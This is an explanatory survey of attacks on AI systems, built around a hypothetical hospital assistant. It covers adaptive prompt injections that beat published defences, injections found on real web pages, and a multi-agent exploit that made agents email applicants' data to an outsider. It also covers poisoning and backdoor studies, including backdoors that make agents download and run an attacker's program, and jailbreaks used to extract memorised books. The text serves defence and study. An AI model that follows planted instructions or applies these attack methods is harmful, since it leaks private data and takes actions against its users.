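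Some of the defences change only the prompt. One marks part of the input with special delimiters, and another repeats the user's request at the end. AgentDojo is a widely used test in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks. Its fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

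Training the model to resist known attacks did no better. Fixed attacks succeeded against one such model, MetaSecAlign, 2% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Four defences used separate detectors to catch hostile text. The adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request to see whether it still makes the same tool calls. The search beat MELON 76% of the time, and 95% of the time once the attackers used knowledge of how it worked.

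Humans still found attacks that the programs missed. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. This doesn't mean that a typical participant would succeed every time.

Defences can still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a limited way to stop unsophisticated attackers. They didn't test Anthropic's classifiers, and most of the detectors they broke were much smaller models. They also assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, so their study tests whether a determined attacker can succeed, not how many attackers would try.

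### When more training attacks didn't help

Developers commonly harden an agent by running an automated attacker against it, collecting the injections that work and training the agent to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported results suggesting that a larger collection of injections may not make the agent safer.

Researchers ran two attack programs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

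He and colleagues suspect that the attack programs find a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, and then reword it thousands of times. The agent learns to resist that trick but remains vulnerable to others. Their program, PIPETTE, gives its attacker an extra reward for successful injections that use a new technique. Agents trained on its collection of injections were successfully attacked on 0% to 10% of tasks when attackers could keep rewriting their injections. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original.

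The comparison between the two collections is suggestive at best. There were only 40 test tasks, so the gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of four set-ups, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. The collections also came from different programs, so they differed in more than size. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. Training on either collection therefore made that model safer, though the larger one apparently helped less.

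### How small failure rates add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence stops 99% of hostile emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 63%, of getting at least one through. If the defence stops 99.9%, the attacker still has a better than even chance after 693 attempts, and sending that many emails costs almost nothing.

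Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker's success over many attempts can be lower or higher than the rate per attempt suggests. The same email may fail every time for the same reason. In He and colleagues' tests, attackers had about 250 attempts at each task but broke at most 10% of the tasks for agents trained with PIPETTE. Independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each would have broken about 92%. But an attacker who learns from failures can do much better than independent attempts would, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks did. A success rate per attempt is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many attempts the attacker had and what the attacker could learn from each.

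### Injections on the public web

Laboratory tests show only what attackers could do, so Google looked for real attacks in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers first searched for familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Many of these early matches were articles about prompt injection. The researchers then had Google's Gemini model classify the intent of each match and checked the results by hand.

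Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners told AI systems to change their tone or add context to a summary. Others promoted their own business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also describes such text as a growing source of tension between websites and the AI systems that use them. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files. Most were crude and looked like experiments or pranks.

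Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many it found, so the increase may be only a few pages. The search also left out most social media and all private email, and email is the route that matters most to the hospital. Because the search started with well-known phrases, it was likely to find crude attacks and miss subtle ones, such as a false claim that company policy requires an extra step. This may partly explain why Google reports that the attacks were unsophisticated.

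The security company Forcepoint found some attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one page contained complete details of a PayPal transaction for any agent able to make payments. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several sites, which suggests shared tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign or reported a loss from any of these pages.

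### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Designers can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. To steal data through an assistant, an attacker needs it to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. The hospital could require a clerk's approval before its assistant sends anything. It would also have to block less obvious ways to send data out, such as an image in a draft that loads from an outside address containing the data.

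Under Meta's "rule of two", published in 2025, an agent working without supervision should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise. The rule covers deleted files and unwanted payments as well as theft. It doesn't guarantee safety, because an assistant that reads hostile emails and patient records but can't send anything may still put a wrong dose into a draft.

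David C cites a simpler principle from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger who emails the hospital has no right to search its records, so a model reading the email shouldn't be able to search them either. This rule is easy to enforce, but it rules out much of what makes the assistant useful, because answering a patient often requires the patient's record.

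CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to keep more of that usefulness by separating planning from untrusted data. One model, the planner, receives the user's request but not the emails, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as a name or a date. An interpreter runs the program and makes the calls. A hostile email can corrupt the extracted data, but it can't add a step to the program.

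A corrupted name could still make the hospital's program fetch the wrong record, so CaMeL labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) says the labels record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules the system's designer wrote. The hospital could forbid sending any value from a patient's record to an address outside that patient's file. The interpreter would then block the email even if the attacker had completely fooled the second model.

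*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found a larger drop in completed tasks on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write the whole program before it sees any data, so the team had to add a description of every tool's output format in advance.

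Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way past the protection when agents work together. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. The first agent handled the database text as untrusted data but included that text in its request to a second agent. The second agent treated the request as its user's words and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The doctor's pasted letter would get past CaMeL in the same way, because the planner treats everything in the user's message as trusted.

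Their remedy passes untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channel. On AssetOpsBench, the channel reduced task completion by a further 3.2 percentage points. The zero is not conclusive, because GPT-5.5 also had a rate of zero without any CaMeL protection, which the team notes may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model. The better evidence for CaMeL is its structure, which keeps untrusted text away from the planner whatever the text contains.

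### Whether injection can be patched

Some attacks on agents can be fixed with ordinary code. Constantin describes research by the company Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside a web browser. The assistant never checked whether a user's click was real, so other browser extensions could forge one and make it read the user's email. A programmer can add that check. The claim that prompt injection can't be patched is about the model itself, and it rests on four premises.

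Current language models receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, though a future design might permanently mark every token with its origin.

Nothing inside the model enforces the authority of one token over another. Training can make the model favour its developer's instructions, and the low attack success rates of some newer models suggest that this helps. But Nasr and colleagues' results show that a model that resists fixed attacks may still be vulnerable when the attacker adapts.

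The third premise, which seems the hardest to escape, is that untrusted text has to influence the output. An assistant couldn't answer an email if it ignored everything in it. It also can't ignore only the requests, since "please call me before Friday" is a request that the clerk needs to know about. Whether a sentence should affect the output depends on its meaning as well as on who wrote it, so even perfect marks of origin wouldn't be enough to decide.

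Finally, attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and defenders can test only some of them. David C makes this point against filters that block known phrases. Endless variation does not by itself rule out a guarantee, because randomised smoothing gives one that covers infinitely many altered images. But that guarantee depends on a measure of distance between inputs, and distance is a poor guide to sentences, where one added word can reverse the meaning.

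Together the premises make a strong case that no known method will make a model immune to prompt injection, but they don't prove that such a method is impossible. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also treats it as a continuing problem.

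The usual reply is that, although all this is true of the model, software outside it can make the hospital's system safe by enforcing the boundary that the model lacks, as CaMeL's interpreter does. This reply is convincing for actions that a designer can describe in advance, such as sending a patient's record to an outside address. It is weaker where the harm lies in the text itself. If a hostile email makes the second model misreport an allergy, the draft will be wrong even though the system followed every rule. For such cases, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

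## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It changes the model's weights, which a hostile email or a false entry in an assistant's memory does not. Suppose the hospital hires a contractor to collect old letters from patients with the staff's replies, and fine-tunes its assistant on these pairs.

A contractor who scrambles many of the training pairs makes all of the assistant's drafts a little less accurate, and the hospital will probably notice in its first tests. The contractor could instead change one chosen answer, such as the blood clinic's telephone number, by altering only the replies that mention the clinic. The assistant would then give everyone the same wrong number until a clerk who knows the right one notices.

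A backdoor is harder to spot because the misbehaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a variant of poisoning. The contractor could add an odd phrase to some of the letters and rewrite the replies to those letters so that they approve a repeat prescription. The finished assistant would handle ordinary letters correctly, but anyone who knew the phrase could get it to draft a reply approving a prescription.

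### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Let x be an ordinary input, y its correct output, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and y* the output the attacker wants. The attacker needs the model to have weights w for which

f_w(x) = y and f_w(T(x)) = y*

The attacker doesn't have to find these weights. The developer's own training program looks for them when it minimises the loss over the whole dataset:

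Σ L(f_w(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f_w(T(x)), y*) over the poisoned examples

A large model can make both sums small at once because it can use the trigger to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. It therefore loses little or no accuracy on clean inputs.

A backdoor can lower a model's score on an accuracy test by at most the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. The test uses ordinary inputs, so this share is normally zero when the trigger is a nonsense phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared a poisoned model of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) with the clean original on eight standard benchmarks. No score differed by more than one percentage point.

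### What 250 documents did

That study came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Its main experiment tested poisoning during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from scraped text. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. It also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The team ran each set-up three times, producing 72 models in total.

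Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

To measure this, the team had the models continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what they wrote. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

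Souly and colleagues put the average poisoned document at 1,680 tokens. That is more than the recipe suggests, presumably because the models' tokenizer breaks gibberish into smaller pieces. The 250 documents then contain 420,000 tokens, which gives these shares:

| Model | Training tokens | Share that was poison | One poisoned token in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
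| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The largest model saw nearly 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the same 250 documents were enough for both.

The result is narrow. It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, which does little harm, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make models write insecure code or bypass safeguards. Anthropic also argues that the number of documents was never the attacker's main difficulty, because an attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one web page in the training data could make that page longer.

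The team also didn't show that such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller test, it gave a model a different backdoor that made it switch to German after a trigger. Fine-tuning the model on German questions with English answers almost removed the backdoor. But that training directly countered the behaviour the team had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose the training so well.

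### Backdoors that survive later training

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier study that poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with four aims. Three of the effects, including gibberish and false beliefs, lasted through later training, but backdoors that bypass safeguards were less persistent.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that types commands on a computer.

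One version used a rare string of punctuation as its trigger, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was triggered by any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in the victim's own request. The team gave the agent 32 tries at each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a success if it issued the malicious command at least once. By this lenient measure, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. Clean training did little to weaken the file-path backdoor, which had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage of that training and 92.7% after the last. Without the trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

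The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger had a success rate of only 3.2% with file paths. The 92.7% rate came from documents that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine repair. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but does not remove a false belief.

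These backdoors took far more than 250 documents. The poisoned 0.1% of the data comes to about 500,000 documents, based on their average length. When the team used only 2,500 poisoned documents, the success rate with the rare string fell to 1.4%, though this was a single training run. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a pretraining backdoor can outlast clean training, but much weaker evidence that a few hundred documents could plant a dangerous backdoor. Two of its researchers also worked on the 2025 study, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

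Fine-tuning experiments also show that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour being taught. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to give a 4-billion-parameter agent a hidden habit of calling a tool. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

### Whether a larger dataset dilutes the poison

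Adding training data makes an attacker's documents a smaller share of the total only if the attacker's contribution stays the same. A developer who needs more text has to scrape more websites, which gives an attacker more places to publish, so a model trained on more data isn't necessarily safer.

A smaller share of poisoned documents protects a model only if the share determines the effect, and in the 2025 study it didn't. The main comparison alone leaves some doubt, because the larger models had more data but larger models also learn from fewer examples, so the two effects might have cancelled out. Runs with half and double the data help to separate them. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether the model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

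Fine-tuning allowed a wider test on a single model. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack passed an 80% success rate with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The team fitted a curve to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required β by only about 17%. The team warns that small changes in the data can produce a different formula, but the weak effect of n is plain in the raw results too. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered more. Over the range they tried, it moved the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

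Dilution sometimes works. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of training on human preferences in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that works whatever the request. Hu and colleagues saw a drop with less poison, but the number of poisoned documents and their share fell together, so the result doesn't show whether dilution caused it.

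Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. Neither set contained any German words. A new copy fine-tuned on both sets answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

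Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Clean examples of the same task, without the name, settle the question. In a simple regression model, the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary prompts with the trigger is

S = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

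Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The team chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give S = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises S to 0.76.

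The German answers disappeared when the team replaced the clean number lists with general instruction data. The experiments used small models and fine-tuning, so they don't show that clean web text strengthens the effect of poisoned data during pretraining.

More training data therefore doesn't protect a model by itself, at least up to 13 billion parameters. Nobody has published the same test on the largest models. Vassilev and colleagues cite a training set of 11 trillion tokens for one large model. In a set that size, 250 documents would be about 0.000004% of the text, which is about 40 times smaller than the smallest share in the study.

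### How poison could reach the hospital

The developer first trained the hospital's language model on web pages, and an attacker can publish pages or edit existing ones. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that a dataset takes from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, and more than a thousand times the share of poisoned text in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If the developer's filters miss such text, any resulting backdoor comes with the file that the hospital downloads, and the hospital never sees the altered pages.

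Expired domains are mainly a risk for image datasets. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, an attacker can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its 400 million images, would cost about $60. This could affect the hospital's X-ray classifier if its developer started from a general image model trained on pictures from such a list.

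The contractor has a more direct route, because they control both the letters and the replies. A stranger can plant a trigger by writing to the hospital, but cannot easily plant the behaviour that goes with it, because staff write the replies that the assistant learns to imitate. Malicious changes are also a risk when hospitals train a model jointly, with each keeping its own records and sending only changes to the weights. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, point out that malicious changes are harder to pick out when the participants' data differ greatly, because honest changes already look unusual.

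An intruder with write access to the hospital's storage can change the letters and replies just before fine-tuning. The same access may also let the intruder alter the weights directly or replace the model with a file that runs malicious code when loaded.

### What recorded origin and hashes prove

Provenance is a record of where each document came from, who supplied it and when. It lets the hospital refuse unknown suppliers and, after an incident, remove everything that one contractor delivered and retrain the model. But a trustworthy source can contain poisoned text, as Wikipedia would after a hostile edit. If a domain expires and changes owner, a record that contains only the web address won't show the change, because the address stays the same.

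A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one character gives a different hash, and with modern methods, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the image list gives the hash of every picture, a developer can detect and discard the attacker's replacements, along with pictures that their owners have changed for innocent reasons. The hospital can also hash its letters on arrival and check them again before fine-tuning. It has to keep the hashes somewhere else, since an intruder who can rewrite the letters could otherwise rewrite the hashes too.

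A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but the file may already have been poisoned by then. If the contractor delivers poisoned letters and the hospital hashes them an hour later, the poisoned letters will pass every hash check from then on.

Hashing the data also doesn't detect tampering with the training process. Training programs use random numbers to shuffle the examples and to vary images slightly. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) reviews attacks that tamper with these numbers, some of which can plant a backdoor while the model stays accurate. Every training file would still match its hash, so the hospital would have to check its training software too.

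### What filters and clean retraining miss

Developers can filter training data for text that seems out of place. A filter that measures perplexity should find documents full of random tokens, though it will also remove some unusual but legitimate text. It is much less likely to catch poison written as ordinary prose, like the programmer's notes in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The number lists in *Homeopathic Learning* contain nothing suspicious, and a developer who tested them by training on them alone would see no effect. *TrojAI Final Report* describes an earlier study in which simple anomaly detection failed to stop poisoned preference data.

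If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents an attacker publishes. If an attacker publishes 2,500 and the filter removes 90%, 250 remain. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting the training text instead of filtering it, in the hope of removing the harmful pattern while keeping the useful content.

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. This is a fair point about a developer that has the training data and a security team. The hospital can inspect its own letters, but not the text the downloaded model was trained on, unless the developer publishes it.

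Further training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, where all the poison came at the beginning, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse gave a success rate above 90%, and that later training on clean human-preference data switched the backdoor off. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived three stages of clean training. The hospital's own fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor in the downloaded model, but it would be unwise to count on that, because letters without the trigger do little to train the model to respond differently when the trigger appears.

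### Searching for the trigger

A defender can also search the finished model for a trigger. The program looks for a short addition t that pushes many different inputs towards the same output:

minimise over t the average of L(f_w(x + t), y*)

This defence uses the same method as the attack on image classifiers, but with one pattern for all inputs. For the X-ray classifier, the defender can try both possible values of y*, "normal" and "refer to a doctor". A small pattern that changes almost every answer is a strong sign of a backdoor, though clean models can also have patterns that cause errors on most images.

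Searching a language model for triggers is much harder. The defender doesn't know which output the attacker chose, and there are too many possible outputs to check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are also 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Search programs use gradients to avoid trying every one, but they can miss the right one. A trigger may also be a writing style or a topic instead of a fixed string. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove that the model has no trigger.

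*SilentCall* reports that clean examples keep the misbehaviour tied to the trigger. If the poisoned examples outnumber them, the model starts to misbehave without the trigger, and ordinary testing can expose it. The attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the backdoor, but not so many that testing reveals it.

Because none of these methods can guarantee a clean model, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, whatever caused them. Restricting an agent's tools limits the damage from a backdoor, as it does from a prompt injection, even if nobody finds the trigger. But it does little to stop either attack from putting a wrong dose in a draft.

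## Private data recovered from a trained model

When the hospital fine-tunes its assistant on patient letters, the model's weights change, and an attacker can sometimes use the finished model to learn about the letters. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce text it was trained on. Model inversion means reconstructing what the model treats as typical of a class, such as the class "refer to a doctor", without recovering a particular training example.

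If the hospital trains only on letters from its cancer clinic, someone who already has a copy of a letter and can show that it was in the training data learns that the patient attended that clinic. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) makes the same point about medical studies, where taking part can indicate that a person has the disease. Extraction could reveal a patient's diagnosis or telephone number to someone who has never seen the letter. Inverting the X-ray classifier would probably produce a blurred composite that identifies nobody.

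In a database leak, an intruder takes complete, exact copies of the hospital's letters from storage. An attack on the model needs only its answers or its weights, but usually gives partial or uncertain results. The hospital could therefore secure its storage perfectly and still expose patients through the model. Careful training also does not stop a thief or a cloud operator from reading the stored files.

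### Comparing losses with and without a record

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest membership attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is low. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this attack on an image classifier, and the attack was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Some images are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them, just as a routine appointment letter is easy for a language model to predict even if it wasn't in the training data.

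Their likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, allows for how difficult each record is. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and notes each model's loss on the record. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group and checks which curve better explains the target model's loss ℓ:

Λ = p(ℓ | trained with the record) / p(ℓ | trained without it)

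Suppose the shadow models have an average loss of 1 on a letter when trained with it and 2 when trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the hospital's model has a loss of 1 on that letter, Λ is e², or about 7.4, which is evidence that the letter was in the training data. If the shadow models' average loss on another letter is 1 either way, a loss of 1 gives Λ = 1, which is no evidence either way. The attack takes a lot of computation because it can require training hundreds of shadow models, and the attacker needs data that resemble the hospital's.

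### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that guess whether a person's data was used to train a model. One is certain about 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Their average accuracy is the same, but the first exposes some people and the second is useless. The team therefore measures the share of people in the training data that an attack identifies (its true-positive rate) when it wrongly flags very few others, for example 0.1%. By this measure, their own attack, LiRA, was about ten times as powerful as earlier ones.

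Even with a low false-positive rate, many of the letters an attack flags can be false alarms if few of the letters tested were in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 letters, 100 of which were in the training data, with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack flags 10 of those 100 letters and about 10 of the other 9,900, so only about half of the flagged letters were in the training data. If half of all the letters had been in the training data, about 99% of the flagged ones would have been. An attacker who already has good reason to suspect that one patient's letter was used is closer to the second case.

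Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA under conditions less favourable to the attacker. Members made up at most 10% of the records, the attacker had to set the threshold using only shadow models, and the target models had been trained to avoid overfitting. The share of flagged records that were members often fell substantially from nearly 100%, and different training runs flagged different records. Starting from a pretrained model, as the hospital does, weakened the attack further. However, these tests used images and shopping records, and the results may differ for letters. Duddu and colleagues note that an attacker can also make membership easier to detect by poisoning the training data, so the hospital has another reason to distrust its contractor's files.

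### Membership in a huge training set

Membership tests work poorly on language models trained in a single pass over an enormous dataset. Researchers often measure these tests by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks on models partway through training. The members were texts already used in training, and the non-members were texts still to come from the same shuffled dataset. On models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none did significantly better than guessing.

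Some earlier successes came from flawed tests. One benchmark used old Wikipedia articles as members (text in the training data) and recent ones as non-members. The two sets contained different words, so a simple word-counting program could identify 94.7% of the members, with a 5% false-positive rate, without using a language model.

The six attacks avoided training many shadow models, so a stronger attack might do better. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). With 128 shadow models per attack, LiRA scored between 0.547 and 0.699 on models of 10 million to about 1 billion parameters that had trained once on their data. This is better than guessing, but few attackers could afford to train that many shadow models. The scores are also averages, so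 some records may be much more exposed.

Membership inference is easier when a model trains on the same data more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the weak results on large models to bigger datasets and fewer passes over the data, which leave less trace of each record.

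The reassuring results for pretraining don't apply to the hospital's letters, because the dataset is small and the model may train on it several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) claims that fine-tuned models leak substantially more than researchers had thought. Its attack takes the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly and compares their probabilities with those from a pretrained model. Anyone can download a suitable pretrained model to attack the hospital's assistant, but the attacker also needs token probabilities from the fine-tuned model. Keeping those probabilities out of the assistant's answers would at least block this version of the attack.

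### When a model memorises text

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights hold a piece of training text in some form, from extraction, where the model outputs it. A model can memorise text that no practical number of prompts would extract.

Repetition increases memorisation because each copy of a text pushes the weights in a similar direction. Larger models also memorise more, according to earlier work summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Longer prompts make memorised text easier to extract because a longer piece of the original leaves fewer possible continuations. The hospital's standard phrases are the most likely to be extracted because they are repeated most, but revealing them does little harm. A detail that appears in one letter is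 less likely to leak than the name, address and diagnosis at the top of every letter to a long-term patient.

The usual extraction test gives the model 50 tokens of a training text and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The probability of an exact match is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the chance of a match is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, it is about 60%. A model that reliably reproduces 50 unusual tokens, roughly 37 words, has therefore almost certainly memorised them.

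Short matches are weaker evidence of memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, had a model with 32 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages for ten tokens. The model reproduced the ending of 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of similar passages it had never seen. About 24% of the apparent extractions could therefore be lucky predictions. The hospital could run the same comparison on its assistant if it kept some letters out of training.

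### Books recovered from commercial models

Books are a useful test because researchers can compare a model's output with the original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Most models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from its opening words.

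Commercial services add safeguards against the extraction of training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested these safeguards in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They tried 13 books on four models, supplying only a short opening from each book and having the model continue. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak.

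Those figures are the extreme cases. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and the team mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. The settings also differed between models, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards. But they show that a deployed model's safeguards can fail to block memorised text.

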